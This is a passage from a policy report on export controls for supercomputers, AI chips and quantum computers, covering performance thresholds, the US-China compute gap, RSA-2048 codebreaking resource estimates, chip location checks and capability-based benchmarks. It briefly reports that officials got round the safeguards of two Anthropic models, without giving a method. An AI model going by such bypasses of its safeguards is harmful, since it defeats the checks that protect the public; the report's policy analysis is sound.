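1. Dividing the peak by 45,360 gives 60.3 teraflops per processor.
2. Multiplying by 64 bits gives a TPP of about 3,860, below the 4,800 line.
3. Dongarra's published speeds for 32-bit and 16-bit arithmetic, 120.6 and 241.2 teraflops, give the same result.
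4. His figure for 8-bit arithmetic does not. It is 1,920 trillion operations per second for each node, or 960 for each processor, which gives a TPP of 7,680.

The highest result counts, so the last figure puts the LX2 well above the threshold. That figure may be a mistake, because the processor's speed doubles when the bit length halves from 64 to 32 and from 32 to 16, but supposedly quadruples from 16 to 8. If it only doubled again, the TPP would stay at 3,860.

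Even then, an American company could not freely sell China a chip like the LX2. The LX2 has at most two processing dies, and a die can't be much larger than about 850 square millimetres, so the chip's performance density would be at least 2.3. A chip this fast almost certainly uses advanced transistors, and with that performance density it would fall in one of the lower control bands.

The TOP500 organisers also rank machines on a mixed-precision test, which allows most of the arithmetic to use shorter numbers if the final answer is accurate enough. LineShine came fourth, with 7.92 exaflops to El Capitan's 16.7. LineShine's score was 3.6 times its 64-bit speed, which is close to its limit, because an LX2 is only four times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic as in 64-bit, while an H100 is about 15 times as fast in 16-bit as in 64-bit.

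LineShine is therefore equivalent to about 41,000 H100s in 64-bit arithmetic but only 11,000 in TPP, or 22,000 if the 8-bit figure is right. At 40% of its peak 16-bit speed, it would need more than three and a half years for the training run that 146,000 H100s could finish in 100 days. But its users have simulated the airflow around a whole aircraft by dividing the space into about ten billion cells. APP suits that kind of work and TPP the training of AI models, so an official with only one of these measures would badly misjudge the machine. Better measurement would not make LineShine controllable, though. The Shenzhen centre has been on the US Entity List since 2021 and now has the fastest scientific computer in the ranking.

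### The gap in computing and in models

The United States is far ahead in AI computing. Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of the world's AI computing since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Huawei's large AI data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap in new chips could widen if exports and smuggling to China stopped. IFP estimated that the United States would then have 21 to 49 times as much computing as China from chips made in 2026, depending on the number format used to measure it.

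The gap between the two countries' best models is much smaller. On an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. The index covers only released models, so it can miss a lead like the one Anthropic had while it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations.

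A country with a seventh of the leader's computing can still be only months behind in models. If the computing needed for a given result falls tenfold each year, Epoch AI's best guess, the follower can repeat the leader's result about ten months later. If it falls by a factor of 2.8 each year, the delay is about 23 months. The actual gap was shorter than either. Distillation from American models probably helps narrow it. American companies also use much of their computing to serve customers, so their largest training runs may not be seven times the size of Chinese ones.

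Chinese developers have complained about the shortage. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, who then led work on Alibaba's Qwen models, said serving customers used up most of his team's computing, while OpenAI could devote huge amounts to research. Developers who are behind have a reason to blame the hardware, but DeepSeek's actions support the complaint. It tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Epoch AI reports that the company went back to Nvidia after Huawei's engineers could not get a training run to finish. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* also says Huawei's chips delayed DeepSeek's next model.

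### Did the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Triolo argues in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework* that the controls have backfired by pushing Chinese companies to replace American chips and chipmaking tools, and by costing American companies the revenue that pays for research. He says the controls also gave China a reason to restrict exports of rare earths, which American missile guidance systems need, and that no one in the US government weighed the costs and benefits before the 2022 rules.

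Some market figures seem to support him. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* reports that, on paper, Huawei's chips now supply more of China's AI computing than Nvidia's do, and Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports a forecast by analysts. But market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency when the US and Chinese governments are both keeping Nvidia out. Huawei could have 90% of Chinese sales even if Chinese AI companies had far fewer chips than they wanted.

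The Chinese government also wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It set up a large national fund for chipmakers in 2014, and in 2017 it adopted a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, as King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?* recounts. Huawei released the first version of its software for AI chips in 2018, a year before the United States put the company on the Entity List. IFP argues that China will favour domestic chips whatever the United States does, so American sales would add to China's computing without displacing Chinese production. The Chinese government's reluctance to allow imports of the H200 in 2026 fits this argument well.

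Triolo could answer that the government became so reluctant because the controls had convinced it not to depend on American suppliers. The controls probably did little to change what the government wanted, but he would be right that they gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have struggled to win. Chinese companies bought about 200,000 A100s in the two years before the 2022 rules and 1.5 million H20s after them, so a national plan had not been enough to make them choose Huawei. More customers could also improve Huawei's software by finding faults in it. Controls on chipmaking equipment, however, work against Huawei, because they limit how many chips it can supply and how good they are.

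The effect of the controls is very hard to separate from everything else, partly because no one can observe what China would have done without them. American private investment in AI is about 12 times China's, according to King's College London, so American companies would have bought far more chips than Chinese companies even without controls. The stockpile of foreign memory postponed much of the effect of the December 2024 rule, while rental and smuggling offset part of the limits on chips.

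The clearest effect of export controls is in Huawei's products. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same processor, but the 950PR has slower memory, probably because Huawei couldn't get enough HBM. It would presumably have kept buying HBM from South Korea if the United States had allowed it. The 950PR's memory moves 1,600 gigabytes per second, 60% less than the 950DT's 4,000, which makes the 950PR much slower at generating text. Half of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will be 950PRs. No one has measured how many months this has delayed the companies that train and run models on them.

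## How can a threshold be set for quantum computers?

Regulators put quantum computers on control lists before the machines had military uses, whereas supercomputers and AI chips already had such uses when they were listed. By the autumn of 2024, several governments required export licences for some quantum computers with as few as 34 quantum bits. Governments worry most that these machines could break the encryption that protects secret communications, which would take at least tens of thousands of quantum bits.

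### Qubits, errors and error correction

A quantum bit, or qubit, is a physical system, such as an atom or a tiny superconducting circuit, that can be in either of two basic states or a combination of them. Describing *n* qubits exactly takes 2^*n* numbers, one for every possible string of zeros and ones, and a single operation can change all of them. But reading the qubits gives only *n* ordinary bits. A quantum computer is therefore faster only on problems for which someone has found a way to make the wrong answers cancel out.

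Factoring is one of these problems. The encryption system RSA relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a very large number, which in RSA-2048 has 2,048 binary digits. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor found a quantum method that would do this quickly. Computers often use RSA or a similar system to agree on a key for an ordinary cipher such as AES, so a spy who breaks that system can get the AES key without trying every possible one.

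Errors are the obstacle, especially in two-qubit gates, in which one qubit affects another. The standard example is the controlled-NOT (C-NOT) gate, which flips the second qubit if the first is a 1. On good machines, one two-qubit gate in every few hundred or few thousand goes wrong. *Building Shor's Algorithm in Lean* (2026), which checks the mathematics of the attack by computer, uses a design for breaking RSA-2048 that needs 6,190 error-free qubits and 2.7 billion Toffoli gates, which act on three qubits each.

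Engineers hope to get there by spreading the information in one reliable "logical" qubit over many physical ones and checking them constantly for errors. For the surface code, the best-studied way of doing this, a common rule of thumb is:

logical error per cycle = 0.1 × (physical error ÷ 0.01)^((*d* + 1) ÷ 2)

physical qubits per logical qubit = 2*d*² − 1

Here *d* is the size of the code, and a cycle is one round of checks. If more than about 1 gate in 100 fails, a larger code raises the logical error rate. An attack that runs 1,400 logical qubits for five days at a million cycles per second needs a logical error rate of around 1 in 10¹⁵. To reach that rate, each logical qubit takes 17,297 physical qubits if 5 gates in 1,000 fail, 1,457 if 1 in 1,000 fails, and 337 if 1 in 10,000 fails. A regulator who counted physical qubits without considering their error rate could therefore misjudge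 the number of logical qubits by a factor of about 50.

### The criteria of 2024

The American entry, 4A906, therefore combines the two. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* (2024) introduced it on 6 September 2024, with these bands:

| Physical qubits | Highest C-NOT error at which the control applies |
|---|---|
| 34–99 | 0.1 per 1,000 gates |
| 100–199 | 1 per 1,000 |
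| 200–349 | 2 per 1,000 |
| 350–499 | 3 per 1,000 |
| 500–699 | 4 per 1,000 |
| 700–1,099 | 5 per 1,000 |
| 1,100–1,999 | 6 per 1,000 |
| 2,000 or more | Any |

A qubit counts towards the threshold only if it works and the machine can fully control it and connect it to other qubits. The entry does not cover annealers, a more specialised kind of quantum computer. It applies to exports to every country, with a presumption of denial for China and a presumption of approval for close allies. Countries with equivalent controls can receive the machines without an individual licence.

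The error limit rises with the number of qubits because a larger machine can correct more errors. The Bureau writes that the tolerable rate levels off at about 1 in 100 once a machine has around 2,000 qubits. Yet the last band has no error limit, so it also covers a machine with 2,000 qubits that are too error-prone for any error correction.

France, Spain, Britain, the Netherlands and Canada adopted matching limits, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mysterious quantum computing restrictions spread across multiple nations*. The United States was slower. Lawfare reports that it was discussing a control-list entry for quantum computers in 2021, but disagreements between departments and fear of harming American companies delayed it. None of these countries waited for agreement in the Wassenaar Arrangement.

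### The choice of 34

Governments have explained their reasons for controlling quantum computers much better than their choice of 34 qubits as the threshold. The Canada Gazette's *Order Amending the Export Control List* (2024) warns that hostile countries could use the technology to access sensitive information. The Dutch government (2024) told parliament that its measures were based mainly on national security and were proportionate and neutral between countries. PC Gamer's *Multiple governments around the world have secretly agreed to restrict the export* reports that Britain refused on security grounds to give *New Scientist* its reasoning. *Export Restrictions for Quantum Computers* (2024), from the German research network DFN, found no valid official justification for the limits and noted that they cover machines too weak for practical use.

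The later American rule does give a reason for its threshold. The Bureau expected a "near-term generation" of machines to reach 34 qubits at the specified error rates, and judged that reaching that size would show a high level of technical sophistication. This supports a threshold of about 34 qubits, but it would support 30 or 40 equally well.

Christopher Monroe, a co-founder of the quantum computer company IonQ, suggested another explanation in the *New Scientist* report *Multiple nations enact mysterious export controls on quantum computers*. Officials may have wanted to restrict machines that ordinary computers can no longer simulate. But he objected that a machine can be hard to simulate without being useful.

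The arithmetic fits this explanation only loosely. Simulating 34 qubits exactly means storing 2^34 (about 17 billion) numbers. At 16 bytes each, they take up 275 gigabytes, which fits in a server with eight H100s. For each gate, the server must read and rewrite all the numbers, which takes about a fiftieth of a second at peak memory speed. The server could therefore simulate 10,000 gates in under four minutes, plus the time its chips need to exchange data. A real quantum computer at the error limit of the lowest band would make one error on average over those 10,000 gates.

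Each additional qubit doubles the memory needed for a simulation, so simulating 50 qubits would take 18 million gigabytes. Purple, the American nuclear weapons computer of 2005, had enough memory to simulate 41. So a threshold of 34 qubits is near the limit for one large server but well below the limit for a supercomputer. Thirty-four is also twice 17, the number of physical qubits in the smallest surface code that can correct an error. That may be a coincidence, and no government has given it as a reason for the threshold.

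### What breaking RSA-2048 would take

In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits and eight hours. Gidney's *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers* (2025) lowered the qubit estimate to fewer than a million, with a running time of less than a week, assuming 1 error per 1,000 gates and a million cycles per second. A method published in 2024 had cut the number of logical qubits to just over 1,000, but it needed 2 trillion Toffoli gates. Gidney kept most of that saving, using 1,399 logical qubits and far fewer gates. He also stored idle qubits in a denser code.

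Researchers have since lowered the estimate by assuming different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) uses codes that pack logical qubits more tightly. Assuming the same error rate as Gidney, it needs fewer than 100,000 physical qubits running for a month. However, each qubit must connect to as many as ten others, instead of four neighbours on a flat chip. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that such a device could be harder to build than a larger, simpler one, and that nobody has yet simulated its codes extensively. The same paper estimates that half a million of the simpler qubits could break 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption, a common alternative to RSA, so RSA may not be the first system to be broken.

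*Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (Pappalardo, 2026) gives the lowest figure. Cat qubits are superconducting circuits designed so that bit flips, one of the two main kinds of error, almost never happen. The estimate assumes that they never happen, and it doubles to about 45,000 qubits in a less favourable case. *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues* (November 2026) mainly makes the attack faster.

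| Estimate | Physical qubits | Time | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | 20 million | 8 hours | Surface code |
| *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, May 2025 | Under 1 million | Under a week | Surface code |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture*, February 2026 | Under 100,000 | A month | Denser codes, more connections |
| Pappalardo, October 2026 | 22,593 | 3.14 days | Cat qubits |
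| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 1 million | 2.66 days | Surface code |
| *Shared Lookups and Lazy Residues*, November 2026 | 51,703 | 13.5 hours | Cat qubits with denser codes |

On comparable hardware, the requirement fell about twentyfold in six years. The further fall to 22,593 depends on hardware that nobody has built at that scale. Gidney's machine is about 29,000 times the size at which controls begin, and Pappalardo's is about 660 times that size.

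The machines that companies and laboratories had announced by the end of 2025 were much closer to the thresholds than to any of these estimates. Google's Willow has 105 qubits and about 3.3 errors per 1,000 two-qubit gates, and China's Zuchongzhi 3.0 has 105 qubits and about 3.8. Both fall outside the 100–199 band, which starts at 1 error per 1,000. Helios, from the company Quantinuum, has 98 qubits and about 0.8 errors per 1,000. That is eight times too many for the lowest band, but with two more qubits Helios would have met the criteria for the next one. (Makers usually publish the error of a gate closely related to the C-NOT, so these comparisons are approximate.)

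In the Stanford team's terms, the upper bound for codebreaking is between about 20,000 and a million physical qubits. Their first premise, that an important military problem needs the machine, is false for any quantum computer near 34 qubits. A threshold that low makes sense only as a way to slow progress towards much larger machines.

### What the two numbers miss

Qubit number and gate error are reasonable proxies for that purpose. Building a few hundred good qubits that work together is hard, and a country that can do it has solved many of the problems of building more. These measures become less informative as error correction improves. For a one-week run at the same gate error, the design in *The Pinnacle Architecture* needs 139,000 physical qubits, while Gidney's needs nearly a million. The export control entry would rate a physical qubit the same in either machine.

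The criteria also leave out speed. Trapped-ion computers, which use electrically charged atoms as qubits, tend to have low error rates but run perhaps a thousand times fewer cycles per second than superconducting ones. By the Pinnacle estimates, a million superconducting qubits with 1 error per 1,000 gates would break RSA-2048 in about eight hours, while a million trapped ions with a tenth of the error rate would take almost three months. The criteria would still rate the trapped-ion computer as more advanced, because they cover only qubits and errors. MTOPS, by contrast, measured hardly anything except speed.

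Gate error is also less fixed than a chip's peak speed, because it depends partly on how well operators calibrate the machine. A buyer might import a computer just outside a band and then tune it until it falls inside. Regulators faced a similar problem in the 1990s, when customers could add processors to a computer after delivery.

A threshold based on logical qubits would better reflect what a machine can do, but an exporter can't determine that number from the hardware alone. It depends on how rare errors have to be and on the error-correcting code, which the owner can change with new software if the connections between qubits allow it. A useful criterion would have to state both how many logical qubits a machine supports and how many operations they can perform before one fails. It would also need regular revision, since better methods have cut the number of logical qubits needed to break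 RSA-2048 from 6,190 to 1,399.

The quantum criteria have one clear advantage over those for ordinary computers. A buyer can't evade them by linking many small machines over an office network, because that network carries only ordinary bits. Combining 33-qubit computers into a larger one requires a coherent interconnect, which passes quantum states between them, and 4A906 covers interconnects designed for controlled machines.

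### Early control and its cost to research

The best argument for acting early is that a limit set just below codebreaking capability would come too late. By then, a restricted country could have spent years learning from imported machines. Better algorithms can also suddenly enable less powerful machines to break codes, and export controls can't stop those algorithms from spreading once they are published. Few companies make quantum computers, and their customers don't yet own thousands of them, so officials can still keep track of individual machines.

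Controls on components may matter more than the limit of 34. The American rule also covers powerful refrigerators for cooling superconducting qubits, chips that work close to absolute zero, and purified silicon and germanium. Sellers normally certify the purity of these materials, so officials can easily check it against a threshold. The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026) cites an analysis by the London institute IISS that found governments are concentrating on parts with few suppliers, many of them European. But a 2025 commentary from RUSI argues that the controls have sped up China's efforts to make its own refrigerators and interconnects. If so, the controls delay China at first but become less effective over time.

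Much of the burden of the controls falls on research. Under American law, showing controlled technology to a foreign employee can count as an export to that person's country. The Bureau wrote that more than half of American degrees in quantum fields go to temporary residents, and that requiring licences for staff from countries such as China would be "devastating" to progress. It therefore gave a general permission for such staff, on condition that employers report on them every year. Carl Williams, a quantum consultant quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), welcomed the alignment with allies but had reservations about the reporting requirement.

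The exemption is sensible for American laboratories, but it weakens the argument for early control, which is largely about know-how. An engineer from Shanghai may learn in California how to build a controlled machine that a university in Shanghai can't easily buy. The cost to trade is harder to judge. The European industry group QuIC has asked for faster licensing, but *Quantum Export Controls* (Ivezic, 2026) points out that QuIC's paper has no data on how long licences take.

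The European Union put quantum computers on its common list in 2025, according to the slides *EU Export Controls regulatory updates*. In the United States, President Trump signed the executive order *Ushering in the Next Frontier of Quantum Innovation* on 22 June 2026. It directs officials to harmonise export controls with allies and to protect the technology without "unduly impacting" innovation. It sets no new threshold, though the law firm Baker McKenzie expects new controls to follow. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule on remote access covers AI chips, not time rented on quantum computers.

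Two provisions of the June order could improve the criteria. The Energy Department must, by 19 December 2026, set up a national centre for measuring the performance of quantum computers. Intelligence and defence officials must report every year, starting by June 2027, on what larger commercial machines mean for national security.

A companion order speeds up the move to encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Baker McKenzie writes that it calls for rules requiring many government contractors to use approved standards, including the new encryption, by the end of 2030. The later a codebreaking quantum computer arrives after that change, the less current traffic it could read, though it could still decrypt old messages that spies had saved.

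## What could replace or supplement technical thresholds?

The criteria for supercomputers, AI chips and quantum computers all use numbers that an exporter can check but that are only loosely related to military danger. Governments could instead control the tools used to make chips, the total quantity of chips, who uses them, or the AI models that run on them. Any of these controls would have to track risk better than a threshold does, at an acceptable cost, and be enforceable.

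### Know-how and key equipment

*An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), by a panel of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board, argued that export controls paid too much attention to products. It is usually called the Bucy report, after the panel's chairman, J. Fred Bucy of the chipmaker Texas Instruments. Four groups studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors, and each concluded that a country becomes more capable mainly by learning how to design and manufacture things. Selling a product usually teaches the buyer little of this. A company that builds a complete factory abroad and trains the staff passes on nearly all of it, and can't take it back.

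The panel wanted controls to concentrate on detailed design and manufacturing instructions, products that come with extensive technical help, and "keystone" equipment, meaning the one specialised machine needed to complete an otherwise general-purpose production line. It would have lifted controls on most other products. It would also have refused exports that gave the receiving country a revolutionary advance, while often allowing those that gave it only the next small step. A single threshold can't make that distinction, because the same machine may be revolutionary in one country and routine in another.

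The Pentagon turned the idea into a list of militarily critical technologies. Betac, a contractor that advised on using the list in licence reviews and in CoCom, concluded that the Pentagon would first have to change how it processed applications.

This approach currently takes the form of controls on chipmaking tools, which the Bureau of Industry and Security extended in December 2024. The clearest example of a keystone machine today is the one that uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and the Dutch government has not let ASML sell it to China. Each machine is enormous and depends on ASML's engineers, so it is far easier to track than a chip. The control has also worked better than most thresholds. China's leading foundry still fits only about half as many transistors into a square millimetre as TSMC does. However, the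 control holds back Chinese phones as well as Chinese weapons, and it costs toolmakers in allied countries a lot of sales.

Tool controls can't replace chip controls, though. A buyer learns almost nothing about making chips from an H200, but can train a model on it the day it arrives. The panel partly allowed for this by advising officials to judge products by their "intrinsic utility" instead of their commercial specifications. Its enthusiasm for freeing products from controls also deserves some caution, because many of its members came from companies that sold those products.

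### The options GAO collected in 2000

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) found the MTOPS limits ineffective and listed twelve alternatives that officials, laboratories and companies had suggested. It did not assess whether they were feasible. Several of these proposals have since been revived.

| Idea | Main objection in 2000 | Later history |
|---|---|---|
| Count a computer's processors | Experts did not agree on what a processor was | Officials rejected it before they adopted APP |
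| Time the computer on a standard program | Results change with the operating system, and makers could design around the test | The criteria still use theoretical speeds |
| Restrict the equipment that links computers | It was cheap and on sale worldwide | BIS limited AI chips' interconnect from 2022 to 2023 |
| Restrict memory bandwidth | None recorded; the idea was still under review | BIS has used it for AI chips since 2025 |
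| Restrict software | Commercial programs spread too easily | BIS listed the parameters of some AI models in 2025 and removed them in 2026 |
| Tag computers and monitor them remotely | It needs the buyer's cooperation and can't show what the computer is doing | Congress is considering location checks for AI chips |

### Moving thresholds and measured performance

Another idea was a threshold that adjusts automatically. Sandia National Laboratories, which works on nuclear weapons, suggested that every six months the Commerce Secretary identify which American processors had gone into mass production. The limit would then be a multiple of the speed of one such processor. Other experts wanted to require licences for any computer fast enough to enter the TOP500 ranking, or perhaps its top 100.

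Either index would take little work to run and would have prevented the delay that left the 7,000 MTOPS limit in place for three and a half years. But a government official told GAO that an index based on sales had nothing to do with national security, and some arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose that ordinary chips get 40% faster each year, and that the computing needed for a given AI capability halves every eight months. A threshold that kept up with the market would rise from a TPP of 4,800 to about 13,200 in three years. A threshold meant to keep the same capability out of reach would have to fall to about 210, less than a fifth of the rating of the largest Jetson Orin board. An index follows only the lower bound on the threshold, which depends on what governments can control. It ignores the upper bound, which depends on the capability they want to keep out of reach. Regular reviews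 of both bounds take more work but make more sense. The group that examined MTOPS in 1997 recommended a review every two years.

Measuring performance on real work would track risk better than TPP does. The H20's TPP is 15% of the H100's, but the H20 generates text faster in long conversations. Because the ranking of chips depends on the test, a regulator would need several tests and would have to control any chip that exceeded the limit on any of them.

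The American laboratories that already examine samples of H200 shipments could run such performance tests. However, better software can raise a chip's score after export, and computer companies told GAO that designers would get round any benchmark. The second objection is weaker against measured performance than against theoretical speed, because a chip that scores badly at running language models is bad at running them, unless the maker has slowed it down in a way that the buyer can reverse.

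### Limits on quantity and on users

The most demanding uses of AI depend on how many chips a country can combine, so a limit on the total number of chips matches the risk more closely than a limit on each chip's performance. The January 2026 rule limits the total, but bases that limit on American sales rather than on the computing needed for any military task. CNAS estimated that the rule would allow China to buy up to 850,000 H200s, nearly six times the number that could train a frontier model for hacking in 100 days. A lower ceiling would be easy to enforce on licensed exports but would not stop smuggling. It could help keep China behind the United States, but it would come too late to deny China enough computing to train one such model, because Chinese organisations already have access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s.

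Rules on users address the risk most directly, because the danger of a chip depends on who uses it and for what, but they are also the easiest to evade. The Bucy panel's chairman wrote that end-use statements "should not be relied upon nor used", and the later cases at Sarov and Changsha support that judgment. Northwestern Polytechnical University has been on the Entity List since 2001 but still rented H200s.

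Officials have responded by restricting whole categories of users. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that they need a licence to supply advanced chips to any company with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. A September 2025 rule went further by extending the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but the government suspended it for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). A company's ownership is easier to check than its intentions, though the shell companies in Costello's network show that it is still not easy. Each broader category also burdens more buyers with no military connection.

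Rules on remote access have a large advantage because the operator keeps the chips and can cut the customer off. Morrison Foerster point out that the November 2026 rule still applies when controlled chips are transferred again or built into foreign-made servers, and that the usual exemption for small amounts of American content does not apply. Enforcement still depends on operators in other countries, who know how much computing a customer uses but often not what for. If they cooperate, supervised rental is probably safer than selling the same chips to China. A government could end the rentals in a crisis, although the customer would keep any model it had already trained.

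### Location checks and other hardware mechanisms

A chip could help enforce the rules by proving where it is. In the simplest design, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signed number, and the server times the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal had to go there and back. Mainland China is farther from Singapore than that. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is but never closer, so a slow reply doesn't show where the chip is. To cheat, a smuggler would have to extract the chip's secret key and put it in a device near Singapore, so the method depends on how well the key is protected.

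In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group that includes Nvidia, called the chip-tracking requirements in a bill before Congress "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview in which Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, said Nvidia staff had told him, "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia did not confirm his account, and Foster had nothing in writing.

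Location checks would help against smuggling. Regular checks could have drawn attention much sooner to the Megaspeed chips that Nvidia could not find. They would not stop a company in Beijing from renting the use of a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would be where it is supposed to be. In 2000, GAO's experts made the same point about tagging, and they also expected legitimate foreign customers to object on privacy grounds.

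Other mechanisms would control what a chip does. Aarne and Petrie write about hardware guarantees, in which a protected component on the chip checks that the chip is being used according to agreed rules. A chip could also stop working unless its maker renewed its permission. A Pentagon official told GAO that some commercial software worked this way and would not run without a key that the vendor supplied each year. Controls based on these mechanisms could match risk much more closely than controls based on a chip's data sheet. But foreign buyers would have to trust the United States not to switch off their data centres, and anyone who stole the keys might be able to switch them off too. The mechanisms would also have little effect on the millions of chips already sold.

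### The bills before Congress in December 2026

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. It contains three measures on chips, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026):

- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track exported AI chips.
- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of chips of the Blackwell class to China for at least 18 months.
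- The MATCH Act would push allied countries to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment.

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, quote Chris McGuire, a former White House official, as saying that negotiators had softened the MATCH Act, but that it would still ban American technology in several important tools that China can currently buy. The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips.

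Congress had not passed the final text by 9 December, though a House vote was possible that week. The measures had been part of the debate over the bill since July, when Beijing called them a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, signalled his support for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). A year earlier, Nvidia had lobbied successfully, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill.

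How well the tracking works would depend on choices the Commerce Department has yet to make. The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March gave the department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be a location signal or merely periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence first. The objection is a good one, and nuclear inspectors make short-notice visits for this reason. Weak inspections would impose most of the paperwork of tracking but catch few smugglers.

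### Controls on AI models

If the danger comes from what a model can do, a government could control the model. BIS tried this in January 2025 with entry 4E091, part of the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered the parameters of unpublished models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, and BIS removed it in November 2026.

The entry itself set a threshold on computing, so better training methods would have made it less effective, as they do with limits on chips. It would also have been very hard to enforce against theft or secret transfers. A model with 70 billion 8-bit parameters is a 70-gigabyte file, which takes less than ten minutes to send over a one-gigabit-per-second connection. And the entry didn't cover published models, which armed forces can already download.

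Restricting access to a model that runs on its developer's own servers is much easier. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days the Commerce Department ordered the company to prevent foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic took both models offline (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026). Officials had reportedly found ways round the models' safeguards (Chow, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*, 2026). The department lifted the restriction on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

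The order took effect faster than any chip control could have, and it applied to the models that worried officials, whatever hardware they ran on. It was also very disruptive for its scope, because an order about foreigners led to a shutdown, presumably because Anthropic could not quickly tell which users were foreign nationals. A narrower order that blocked only hacking tasks or unverified customers would have been less disruptive, but it would have depended on the same kind of safeguards that officials had reportedly bypassed.

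### Gupta and Reddie's benchmarks

Gupta and Reddie want governments to say what they are trying to prevent before choosing what to measure. They consider an AI system of any size weaponised if someone deliberately uses it to do harm, or if it is already able to do harm, whatever its developer intended. The harm can be to bodies, computer systems or minds. Giving one side a lopsided advantage in a conflict also counts, as does substantial help towards any of these ends.

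Regulators would apply the definition through benchmarks that specify the data, the measure of success, the conditions and the hardware. They would test whether a system can perform a dangerous task, since a model can answer many questions about nerve agents without being able to design one. A chemical test would require the model to propose a new toxic molecule or a workable way to make it. A hacking test would measure how long a model takes to produce a working exploit in an isolated system. A military test might measure target recognition when the sensors are damaged or jammed.

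The process would go roughly like this:

1. A chipmaker that wants an export licence for a new product gives evaluators limited access to it.
2. Researchers build the best systems they can with that hardware and with shared data.
3. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them continuously on a secure public computing facility.
4. If a dangerous task turns out to need less hardware than before, the Commerce Department changes its thresholds.

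Gupta and Reddie's proposal would keep thresholds but give them a better basis. In its last step, the results of capability tests done long before export would determine the number that a customs officer checks. The officer couldn't apply such a test to a chip at the border, because a chip has no hacking skill until someone loads a model onto it, and the officer can't know which model that will be. The earlier tests would supply what the Stanford team tried to get by asking engineers for the least powerful computer that would do the job.

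The answer works, but it also exposes a limit of the method, because for some tasks the tests would show that the required hardware is too common to control. A gaming card can train the warship detector in a few hours, and no government can keep gaming cards from a country that wants them. Chip controls won't help in such cases, and knowing that is useful but doesn't remove the danger.

Their definition is also hard to apply. They exclude a crop-monitoring model that would need substantial retraining to find military targets, but include systems that need only minor changes. Brief training was enough to turn an ordinary object-recognition program into a warship detector, so most such programs might count as weapons. Gupta and Reddie acknowledge, among other problems, that developers could train their systems to the tests and that whoever has access to the testing facility would gain an advantage.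 The running costs would be considerable, but small compared with the value of the chip sales that now depend on less well-founded thresholds.

### Faster adoption at home

A country can also protect a lead by using its technology sooner. The Bucy panel listed continued research as one way to preserve lead time. In 2000, GAO wanted the Pentagon to work out countermeasures to the computing that other countries would get anyway. The Commerce Department replied that the best countermeasure was to make sure American forces and defence companies kept their access to advanced computers. Besides access, the capacity to adopt a technology depends on money and organisation.

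Faster military adoption of AI could save more time than the American lead in models provides. Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025. Project Maven took about nine years to go from its first algorithms to a permanent line in the defence budget, and cutting a process of that length by a tenth would save almost eleven months. Judging by the Government Accountability Office's 2025 audit, the armed services could save time by sharing data more freely, avoiding duplicate work and passing on the lessons of experiments. For hacking, the equivalent is to fix hospitals' and power companies' software before rivals have models as good as the best American ones.

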